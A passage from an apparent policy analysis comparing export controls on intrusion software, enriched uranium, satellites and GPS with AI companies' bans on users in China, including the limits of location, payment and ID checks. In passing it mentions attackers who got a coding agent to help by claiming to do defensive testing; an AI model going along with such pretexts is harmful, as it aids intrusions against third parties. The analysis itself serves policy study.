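The US government dropped the draft and tried to renegotiate the underlying text at Wassenaar. Defense Daily's *U.S. Unsuccessful In Renegotiating Wassenaar International Intrusion Software Export Controls* reports that it failed at the December 2016 meeting. A year later the members agreed to three changes, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes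 a spyware console better than a sandbox. They also excluded ordinary software updates and exempted technical information exchanged to fix a flaw or respond to an attack. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the principle of controlling digital weapons but noted how controversial the Arrangement was among security specialists.

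BIS published its new rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule keeps a licence requirement but adds an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without applying for one. The exception does not cover countries under American embargo or, with a few exemptions, the governments of a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. It covers private customers in the countries of greatest concern only in certain cases, such as when they are banks or hospitals or need the tools to fix a flaw. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

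The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to produce 170 more licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. It had no trade figures for the new categories and estimated them from broader export data, so the number is rough, but it is far below the thousands that Google alone had feared. BIS received twelve comments on the new version, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2022), a notice that delayed the rule's start to March 2022. It issued a final text that May.

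The number is small partly because the new entry covers less than it appears to. Many commercial testing products encrypt their traffic, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that these products stay under the older encryption controls, which have their own exceptions.

### One exploit under both rules

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a router made by a company in Osaka. She writes an exploit that reliably takes over the router, and sends it privately to the company so its engineers can fix the flaw. She also sends notes on how the exploit gets past the router's protections.

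Under the 2015 draft she could send the exploit without a licence, because intrusion software was not on the list. According to the official guidance that Bratus quotes, she could also send the notes without a licence if she expected the information to become public. If she and the company meant to keep it private, the notes counted as technology for developing intrusion software, and she would need a licence to send them to Japan.

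This gave researchers a reason to publish the method before a repair was ready, which helps attackers, because publication needed no permission. Without the notes, the Osaka engineers would have to work out the method for themselves. Bratus warned that a manufacturer in this position often blocks the one exploit it has seen and leaves the underlying flaw in place. BIS had said that information about a flaw and its causes would not need a licence. But for a previously unknown flaw, that information is often most of what someone needs to write the exploit, so the researcher could not easily tell which paragraphs of her notes she could send without a licence.

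Under the 2021 rule she can send both. The exploit is still not on the list, and the exemption for "vulnerability disclosure" covers the notes because she is sending them to people responsible for fixing the flaw so that they can fix it. BIS answers almost exactly this question in its guidance and says she needs no authorisation.

The answer can change if she sends something other than the notes, or sends the same notes to someone else. If the router came from a Chinese government laboratory, the notes would still be exempt, but she would need a licence to send the program she uses to generate and deliver exploits. If she sold the notes to a broker who trades in exploits, the disclosure exemption would not apply, because the broker would not fix anything. A sale to a private broker in a friendly country might still qualify under the general exception, unless she had reason to know that a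 customer would use the method to break into someone's system.

### Spyware vendors after the controls

The rules eventually stopped obstructing researchers, but they were originally meant to restrain the spyware trade. In Europe, they allowed prosecutors to bring charges over unlicensed sales. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, a German spyware company that was already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

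But a licensing rule stops a sale only if the government wants to stop it. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it in 2016, after leaked files revealed the company's customers. Greece has acknowledged licensing exports of the spyware Predator to Madagascar. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but follows its control list, approved foreign sales of NSO Group's phone spyware, Pegasus.

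In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. The count includes equipment for unlocking phones that police already hold. It shows that a government looking for a supplier could usually find one, but not how many governments would have bought spyware without the controls.

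Vendors also regularly change their names and move between jurisdictions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), which mapped 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. Candiru, an Israeli company, registered four new names in its first six years. Intellexa, the group behind Predator, moved its operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating a van full of its surveillance equipment in 2019. Both countries apply the same EU control list, so the advantage of such a move is a more accommodating licensing office. In late 2021, Israel sharply cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell, and several Israeli specialists then set up new firms in Barcelona.

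In November 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. Unlike the Wassenaar entry, which restricts what a vendor sells, a listing restricts what it can buy, and it works even if the vendor's own government approves of the business.

Defenders of the listings can point to the damage they did to spyware companies. Within weeks of NSO's listing, the credit rating agency Moody's warned of a growing risk that the company would default on about $500 million of debt. The listing also gave suppliers and banks a reason to avoid NSO. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris gave up talks on buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. The United States listed Intellexa in 2023 and added financial sanctions in 2024. The security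 company Recorded Future then saw activity fall on the servers for Intellexa's Predator spyware, but it found new servers within months and signs of a new customer in Mozambique the following year. NSO also survived, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it.

The listings therefore raised costs and interrupted business. Beyond a few prosecutions, there is no comparable evidence that the Wassenaar entry had an effect. The delay for a government that wanted spyware was probably short, because it could switch to an unlisted vendor.

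### Rules based on capability

The opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus treats the 2015 failure as proof that no law can separate attack from defence when both use the same technology. It leaves out the 2021 rule, which separates them by who receives the material and what they will do with it. The 2015 draft failed mainly because it tried to separate them by what the software could do.

Recipient and purpose are workable tests when the exporter knows the recipient. The researcher in Chicago can check that she is writing to the router company. An AI provider with millions of customers usually cannot make such a check, and the hackers who used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 had told it they were doing defensive testing. The wording of a request does not help much either. The bypass report behind the June 2026 order involved asking a model to read code and fix its flaws, which is routine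 for a defender but also reveals to an attacker where the flaws are.

The 2021 rule would probably not reach a hosted model. It covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software, and a general-purpose model that can write exploits does not fit that description well. Under BIS guidance, American export regulations also do not control services, and running testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export. A government that wanted to cover hosted models could drop the words "specially designed" and count remote use as an export. Without exemptions for defenders, those changes would recreate the problem of 2015 on a larger scale, since the same model may be helping the Osaka engineers with their repair.

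## Enriched uranium, satellites and GPS: customers who depended on one supplier

For about twenty years, almost everyone outside the communist countries who needed enriched uranium got it from the US government, whereas spyware had many sellers. By the late 1960s the government was selling enrichment mostly as a service. A foreign electricity company sent uranium to an American plant, paid to have it enriched, and received material it could use in a reactor but could not make itself. A customer of a hosted model is in much the same position, so enrichment is the closest precedent for withholding a service to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

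Most power reactors need uranium in which about 3 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent, and enrichment raises the share. Enriching it further, to about 90 per cent, makes material for a bomb, so a country that owns an enrichment plant has a route to a weapon. For this reason, the United States wanted other countries to buy enrichment for their reactors rather than build their own plants.

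Neff and Jacoby's *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (1979), a study for the US Department of Energy, found that American contracts still served roughly 90 per cent of demand outside the centrally planned economies. But a fuel cut-off works slowly. They estimated that most major nuclear countries could keep running for three to six years without new uranium, and for several years without new enrichment, because fuel takes a long time to make and utilities held large stocks. An oil embargo would affect the economy within about three months. Losing access to a hosted model takes effect at the next request, because users can't stockpile answers to future questions.

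### The closed order book

In 1973 the US government replaced its flexible enrichment contracts with rigid ones. Customers had to order a reactor's first load of fuel eight years ahead and commit soon afterwards to about ten years of reloads, with heavy penalties for cancelling. Utilities rushed to sign. By July 1974 the government had new contracts for 166 gigawatts of reactor capacity (a large reactor is about one gigawatt) and unfilled requests for another 91, of which 75 came from abroad. It then stopped taking orders. It gave some of the remaining customers contracts that were conditional on the United States approving the recycling of plutonium as fuel, but President Nixon later promised to honour them regardless.

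The closure was a response to full order books, not a nonproliferation measure. In the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), Bill Voigt, the Energy Department official in charge of enrichment, explained that the three American plants had sold everything they could produce, even after a planned expansion. When a commissioner asked whether it had been clear at the time that customers could not use fuel as fast as they had ordered it, Voigt agreed that it had. Foreign customers were therefore turned away even though much of the capacity already sold would not be needed on schedule. The government also wanted private companies to build the next plants, but Congress never passed the bill that would have arranged this.

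Restrictions meant to prevent proliferation came later. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. France and West Germany were also arranging to sell countries such as Pakistan and Brazil technology for enrichment or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American supply conditional on international inspection of all a customer's nuclear facilities, including those that used nothing American. It also required the US government to seek more control over reprocessing, and it applied to customers who already had agreements.

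Canada had tried something similar with uranium ore. In 1977 it stopped shipments to Japan and much of Western Europe to get stricter terms, after its officials checked that no power station would lose output. Neff and Jacoby describe the result as a compromise. The Europeans accepted new inspection agreements, and Canada suspended its demand for a veto over reprocessing.

### Fuel for Tarapur

The new American law had its hardest test at Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American-built reactors. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply all of the station's fuel for thirty years. In return, India would use no other enriched fuel there and would accept inspections at the site. After 1978 India refused to open its other facilities to inspectors, and American officials had to decide whether to break the 1963 agreement.

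In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against licensing two shipments of uranium fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power station. President Carter overruled it, the House voted to stop him, and the Senate allowed the shipments by two votes. Carter's officials feared that if the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, India would consider itself free to end the inspections there and extract plutonium from the used fuel. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier. China and Russia later sold fuel for the station too.

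Another supplier was available, with American consent, and Tarapur kept running. India never accepted inspection of all its facilities, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again. Even a complete cut-off would probably not have delayed an Indian bomb, because the plutonium for India's weapons came from other reactors. The United States hoped India would show restraint on weapons in exchange for the fuel it needed for electricity, but India valued the weapons more.

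### Urenco and Eurodif

Two European enrichment companies ended the American monopoly. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco, which made its first commercial deliveries in 1976. Eurodif, a French-led venture with Belgium, Spain, Italy and Iran, followed in 1979. Both companies were founded before the American order book closed, so they were not a response to it. Neff and Jacoby date the planning to 1968, Urenco's founding to 1970 and Eurodif's to 1972. European utilities also began signing contracts for Soviet enrichment in 1970.

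The Europeans had commercial reasons for wanting their own supply. French, German and Swedish companies were starting to sell reactors in competition with American ones, and a reactor is easier to sell with a promise of fuel. In 1971 Washington offered to share enrichment technology, but on terms that protected American suppliers. This strengthened the suspicion that its security arguments were a cover for commercial interests.

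American decisions did affect how quickly customers left. According to Neff and Jacoby, the rigid contracts and the closure damaged confidence in the United States as a long-term supplier and hastened commitments to the Soviet and European alternatives. The 1978 act then gave customers another reason to worry. Voigt told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the owners of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had recently cancelled American contracts worth about $1 billion. The Germans went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, even though both charged $20 to $30 more per unit of enrichment work than the American price of about $89.

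It is hard to say how much of that premium was for security of supply. Voigt accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to use Urenco, and Spain was a part-owner of Eurodif. But he had also spoken to the German companies individually, and they doubted they could get their fuel out of the United States. One utility manager said he could be sued, or even imprisoned, if he failed to produce electricity. Voigt wanted five-year export licences, so that customers would know the US government would not change its mind between reloads.

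By 1998 the United States had about 37 per cent of the world enrichment market, against 23 per cent for Eurodif and its French parent and 11 per cent for Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its earlier 90 per cent share was of the non-communist market only, so the comparison exaggerates the fall, but the monopoly had plainly gone. *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed the decline to slower growth in nuclear power, foreign competition and utilities reselling fuel they did not need. Technology also mattered, because Urenco's centrifuges used a small fraction of the electricity that the old American plants did, and the Energy Department had cancelled its own centrifuge plant in 1985.

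The United States once had a monopoly on enriched uranium but now buys it from foreign suppliers. The last large American-owned commercial enrichment plant closed in 2013. Power Magazine reports that Urenco's plant in New Mexico now supplies about a third of American demand, and Sobalvarro (2025) expects the United States to need more enriched uranium from allies by 2028 as it gives up Russian fuel.

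For nonproliferation, the spread of enrichment plants mattered more than the loss of market share. Neff and Jacoby warned in 1979 that insecure fuel supplies would push countries to build their own plants. Iran, which had lent $1 billion to the Eurodif project, received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home, though it is also a convenient reason for a government that wants the option of a bomb. Pakistan's programme began with centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from a Dutch company working for Urenco in the 1970s. Urenco already existed, so the closed order book did not cause that theft, but the theft shows that each new supplier is another place from which the technology can leak.

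### Miller's selection argument

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions succeed mostly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. A government deciding whether to start one first considers what it would lose. If it depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat of sanctions, it never starts. The governments that start anyway are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions fall on the states least likely to give in, and their visible record is poor. If he is right, the record so far, which suggests that withholding supply annoys allies and fails against determined states, leaves out most of the successes.

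A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose thirty states want a nuclear bomb, and twenty of them depend on the United States. Eighteen of the twenty believe the threat of sanctions and never start a programme. The other two think the threat is a bluff, start a programme, and give it up after being sanctioned. The ten independent states all start programmes and continue despite sanctions. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of two in twelve, or 17 per cent. But the policy stopped twenty of the thirty states, or 67 per cent.

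Nicholas Miller studied American sanctions over nuclear programmes, using a new list of them and a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, that sanctions stopped an existing programme in only three of 22 cases. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that required penalties. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller* (Brown University). No country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

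South Korea and Taiwan, his main cases of states that had already started, both began before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment. South Korea was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1975. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military protection against North Korea, and Seoul suspended the talks early in 1976. After American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but secret work continued. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

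Jang explains in *Dealing with Allies' Nuclear Ambitions* that both governments had wanted the bomb because they feared the United States would abandon them. Their dependence on the United States made the American threat so powerful, but it had also led them to want a weapon. A supplier that uses such a threat too freely may convince its clients that they were right to fear abandonment.

The reviewers broadly accept that sanctions worked but question how much they explain. Saunders and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s, so several policies changed at nearly the same time. There is also little evidence of what the targets were thinking. Taiwan may have believed the threats but carried on because it expected to hide the work. Jayita Sarkar, one of the reviewers, adds that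 Washington made exceptions when it had other interests at stake, including the fuel for India and its tolerance of Pakistan's programme during the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

In his reply to Saunders and colleagues, Miller makes a fairly strong case that the treaty doesn't explain why American-aligned states stopped trying to get nuclear weapons. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. Export controls don't explain it well either, because the Soviet Union also took part in them, yet the states that stopped trying were aligned with America. Miller doubts that controls on supply achieve much without the threat of penalties.

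That last point limits how far his findings apply to cutting off a service. South Korea stood to lose military protection, loans and trade, and fuel was a small part of the threat. The selection argument is still a good reason not to judge cut-offs only by the cases in which a government used one. But anyone who claims hidden successes should be able to name the states that were tempted and held back, as Miller does.

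### Satellites on the munitions list

In the 1990s American companies made most of the world's commercial communications satellites, and some of their customers launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after lift-off. Engineers from the manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, helped review the Chinese investigation, and members of Congress concluded that the engineers' advice could improve China's missiles. Congress moved all commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

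The change was aimed at China but affected every foreign buyer. A Canadian or French company now needed an arms export licence for a communications satellite, and often for technical discussions about it. The change also affected satellites built abroad with American parts. Under the dual-use rules, a foreign product with only a small share of American components is usually free of American control. The munitions rules had no such minimum, so a European satellite with a single American part could need State Department approval before it was sent to another country.

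European manufacturers began to use the absence of American parts as a selling point. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold a version of its satellites as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

The Economist reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from an average of 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent. A 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department estimated that the rules cost the industry about $588 million a year in lost sales between 2003 and 2006, and another $49 million a year in compliance. The estimate of lost sales came from the companies, which wanted looser rules.

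The fall in market share has other explanations too. In the late 1990s, American companies were building two large satellite telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share just before the rules changed. Both networks then went bankrupt, the wider telecommunications boom collapsed, and orders fell sharply. European manufacturers were also merging into larger firms with government support. In a market of perhaps twenty large satellites a year, a few orders can change market shares considerably. Space Systems/Loral was among the leading sellers of large communications satellites in the late 2000s, while still under the munitions rules. The controls very probably reduced American firms' sales, but the drop from 83 to 50 per cent is too large to attribute to them alone.

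The controls kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, and China lost most of its Western launch customers for years. But they had no visible effect on the rockets themselves. China's Long March family had no outright failure between late 1996 and 2011, and the 1999 order came too late to stop what engineers had already disclosed in 1996.

Leaving American suppliers also proved harder than the advertising suggested, because a customer can depend on a supplier several steps up the chain without knowing it. In 2013 the State Department reached an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, an American electronics company that had exported controlled components without the right licences. Some of the components had ended up in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product.

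In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to decide which list satellites belonged on, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China stayed. It took fifteen years for the rules to distinguish China, the country Congress was worried about, from customers that didn't concern it.

### GPS and Galileo

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military system that anyone can use for free. A receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Until 2000 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, while American forces had a separate, accurate signal. Radio signals travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so tiny timing errors could make civilian positions wrong by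 up to about 100 metres.

Users soon found a way around this. A receiver at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives it, work out the error in each satellite's signal, and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. This reduced the error to 10 metres or less. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections to ships, removing an error that the military had added. The military had itself switched the degradation off during the Gulf War, because many American soldiers were using civilian receivers.

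President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, which gave civilians around the world better GPS service. The United States kept control of the system, and Clinton said in his statement that the country could now deny GPS in a particular region when its security required it.

The timing suggests that the degraded GPS signal was only part of the reason for Europe's own system, Galileo. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, while the signal was still degraded, but European governments approved the main funding in March 2002, almost two years after the signal improved. If poor accuracy had been the main reason, the project should have lost support by then. Governments were still worried about relying on a system that a foreign military could restrict. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a vassal without Galileo.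 That same month, the Pentagon wrote to European defence ministers to object to the plan.

The Commission also had an industrial motive, since it expected the project to create more than 100,000 jobs. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of the system but were less convinced, and when the arrangement collapsed in 2007, the European Union paid instead. Few customers would pay for a second signal while the first was free and reliable. The demand for independence came from governments, which took almost eighteen years to get from the proposal to the first public services in December 2016. Most phones now use GPS and Galileo together.

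Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, reduced American leverage before its first operational satellite launched. The Pentagon's main objection was that Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal, so jamming one would disrupt the other. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to keep the signals separate. The United States now has to deal with signals it does not own if it wants to deny an enemy satellite navigation.

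### When dependence gives leverage

South Korea gave in and India did not, though both relied on the United States for reactor fuel. India needed the fuel for one power station and could get it from France, while South Korea also needed an ally that would keep troops on its soil, and no other country was offering to. Leverage depended on how much the customer would lose overall and how badly it wanted what it was asked to give up, and a supplier's large share of the market for one product was a poor guide to either.

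A government also has no reason to comply with a demand if it expects to be punished either way. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the United States has undermined its own threats by punishing states after they made concessions. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped to overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while it was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

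The allied customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 could do even less to regain access, because nobody had asked them to change their behaviour. A cut-off of that kind may deny a capability for a while, but it can't deter anyone. Customers learn from it that good conduct will not protect their access, much as European satellite buyers learned from the munitions rules in 1999.

Whether customers then leave depends on the price and who pays it. German utilities accepted a premium of up to a third because a European plant was already running and their government wanted them to use it. Galileo cost billions of euros, and private companies would not fund it. Switching to a comparable AI model from another supplier can take only days and is far easier than changing the source of a reactor's fuel, but building such a model is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of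 staying at the leading edge grows 2- to 3.5-fold each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems. American leverage over an ally's AI users therefore depends largely on whether anyone else, including a Chinese developer, offers them a good enough model.

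## Bans by OpenAI and Anthropic on users in China since 2024

American AI companies refused customers in China before any government ordered them to. OpenAI has barred users in China since ChatGPT's early days, and Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. OpenAI tightened its enforcement in 2024, and Anthropic did so in 2025 and 2026. These bans apply to hosted models, so they offer more direct evidence of what a cut-off can do than the uranium and satellite controls do.

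### Rules on location and ownership

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their access to its API. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes a spokeswoman who described "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions the company did not support. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July and names China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the countries affected. The policy was not new, but according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, OpenAI appears to have been serving API customers in unsupported countries anyway, so existing customers lost access.

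OpenAI also warned developers whose apps had users in unsupported countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one developer who tried to comply by blocking those users, but ran several projects with different API keys and could not tell which key their requests came through.

Before the block began, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a developer backed by Tencent, posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their models, BNN Bloomberg reports. *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (Zhang, 2024), a column published in the state newspaper China Daily on the day the block started, conceded that start-ups built on OpenAI's API might suffer but suggested that the loss might push them to innovate. A state newspaper would probably publish that view whether or not it was true. Still, a start-up that needed a model to answer customer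 enquiries had other suppliers within days, so the block caused almost no delay for that use. The notices are not evidence that the Chinese models of 2024 could replace OpenAI's for harder or more dangerous work.

A Chinese company can get around location checks by buying access through a subsidiary in another country. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* addressed this by extending the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies the rule might affect.

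Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that products built on Claude could therefore end up serving the military. It also worried that these companies would train rival models on Claude's answers, which is a commercial concern as well as a strategic one. But Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) put Anthropic's expected loss of revenue from the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

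*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports from July 2026 that Ant Group and ByteDance had been reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services despite the rule. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts around the world, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

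Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes an updated policy, in force since 12 November, that bases eligibility on where users are and who owns their company. Anthropic may ask for a government ID and a selfie if someone connects from an unsupported area or seems to be reselling access.

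### What each check shows and misses

A network address shows roughly where a connection joins the internet, but not who is using it. The provider can easily check the address on every request, which stops people who make no effort to hide. However, the address may not match the user's location. If a German company routes its traffic through an office in Hong Kong, its staff in Munich will appear to be in China. A user in China can also appear to be abroad if their traffic reaches the internet through another country.

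*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) notes that OpenAI required a phone number from a permitted country for early ChatGPT accounts. A phone number shows which country's operator issued it, but people often keep their old number when they emigrate, and a check at sign-up cannot show who will be using the account a year later.

Payment details show where a customer banks and can link accounts that share a card, but they are weak evidence of where the customer lives. A Chinese student in Toronto may pay with a card from home, and the overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company will probably have a local card. Anthropic seems to accept this. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史* (a short history of Claude account bans), reports that Claude's payment page now offers UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and lets customers choose China as their billing region.

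Ownership checks apply only to organisations, and they take work because many countries do not publish who owns a company. Ownership percentages can also understate control. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Singapore. The Beijing company's share of the start-up is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), yet it can outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's rule can still cover the start-up because it includes control as well as the 50 per cent threshold, but someone has to judge who controls the start-up.

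An identity document is the best evidence of who a person is, as long as the same person keeps using the account. But a passport shows citizenship, while Anthropic's policy is based on location and ownership. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from users who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

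Users who showed Chinese passports to verify their identity have had mixed results. EconoTimes describes one who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others continued to use Claude. Users reported all of these cases themselves, and Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had done or how many accounts it had closed after them.

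Combining several signals reduces mistakes, but even a low error rate affects many people when a service has hundreds of millions of users. Consider a hypothetical service with 300 million users, 3 million of them in a barred country. If its screening blocks 90 per cent of those 3 million and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, it shuts out 2.7 million people in the barred country and 1.485 million elsewhere. More than a third of those who lose access are therefore blocked by mistake, while 300,000 people in the barred country keep theirs.

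Suppose that a hacking group in the barred country needs only one working account and tries to open 20. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the screening, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The provider could make the screening stricter, so that it catches 97 per cent of barred users but wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate ones. That would shut out 5.94 million legitimate users and cut the group's chance to about 46 per cent. The group could then raise its chance to about 90 per cent by making 75 attempts.

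Real attempts are not independent, because a provider that notices a shared card or device can close all the accounts together, and a group can improve its chances by studying its failures. But a wrongly excluded translator in Lisbon is unlikely to try even twice, let alone 75 times.

Anthropic's error rate is not public. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The figure rose to 1.45 million for the second half of that year (January 2026 edition) and to 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). These totals cover every kind of violation, including many unrelated to location, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

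袁 reports 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, of which 42,000, or about one in nine, succeeded. The successful appeals equal 0.4 per cent of the bans, but the true share of mistaken bans is probably higher because many people never appeal. One long-standing user in China, who at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid notice, eventually lost his account because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18.

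Bans can also come after customers have already used and paid for a model. According to 袁, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. 袁 assumes that users in China account for a good part of this revenue, but the figure covers all violations.

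### Two studies of early bans

The first attempts to measure use under a ban date from 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. They are now mainly of historical interest because models were far weaker then and OpenAI had not yet tightened its enforcement.

Bao and colleagues looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They ran the classifier on tens of thousands of newer preprints and compared countries where ChatGPT was available with countries where it was not, mostly China.

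By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, had not yet opened to the general public. Over the whole period, the rate was higher in countries without legal access than in those with it, by 7.9 percentage points for biology and medicine and 2.2 points for a sample from other fields such as physics and computer science.

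The ban may have reduced use even though use was higher where it applied. Chinese scientists who have to publish in English have more reason to want help with it than scientists in Britain, and they might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal. To test whether language explained the difference, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in those without access. This comparison makes language a less likely explanation, but China dominates the group without access and may differ from South Korea or Japan in other ways.

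The study also reports no significant difference in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. But few scientists were using ChatGPT then, so an effective ban would have been hard to detect. The classifier's baseline rate in those weeks was only 2.6 per cent, and it had wrongly flagged 2 per cent or more of biomedical abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

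The later gap is good evidence that a loosely enforced ban did not stop scientists from using AI to polish their abstracts. But polishing an abstract takes only one request, which a friend abroad could send. An intrusion into a company's network may take many thousands of requests, so a ban could hinder intrusions even if it does nothing to prevent polishing.

Italy is a test case because access ended suddenly there. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see whether Italian programmers got less done than those in neighbouring countries.

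*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the chance of an Italian programmer releasing software fell by about half for two working days. People still quote this figure, but the economists replaced the paper a year later. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), studied over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant effect on overall output. Italians did resolve fewer reported problems in their code, but less experienced programmers produced more, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers on programming were often wrong.

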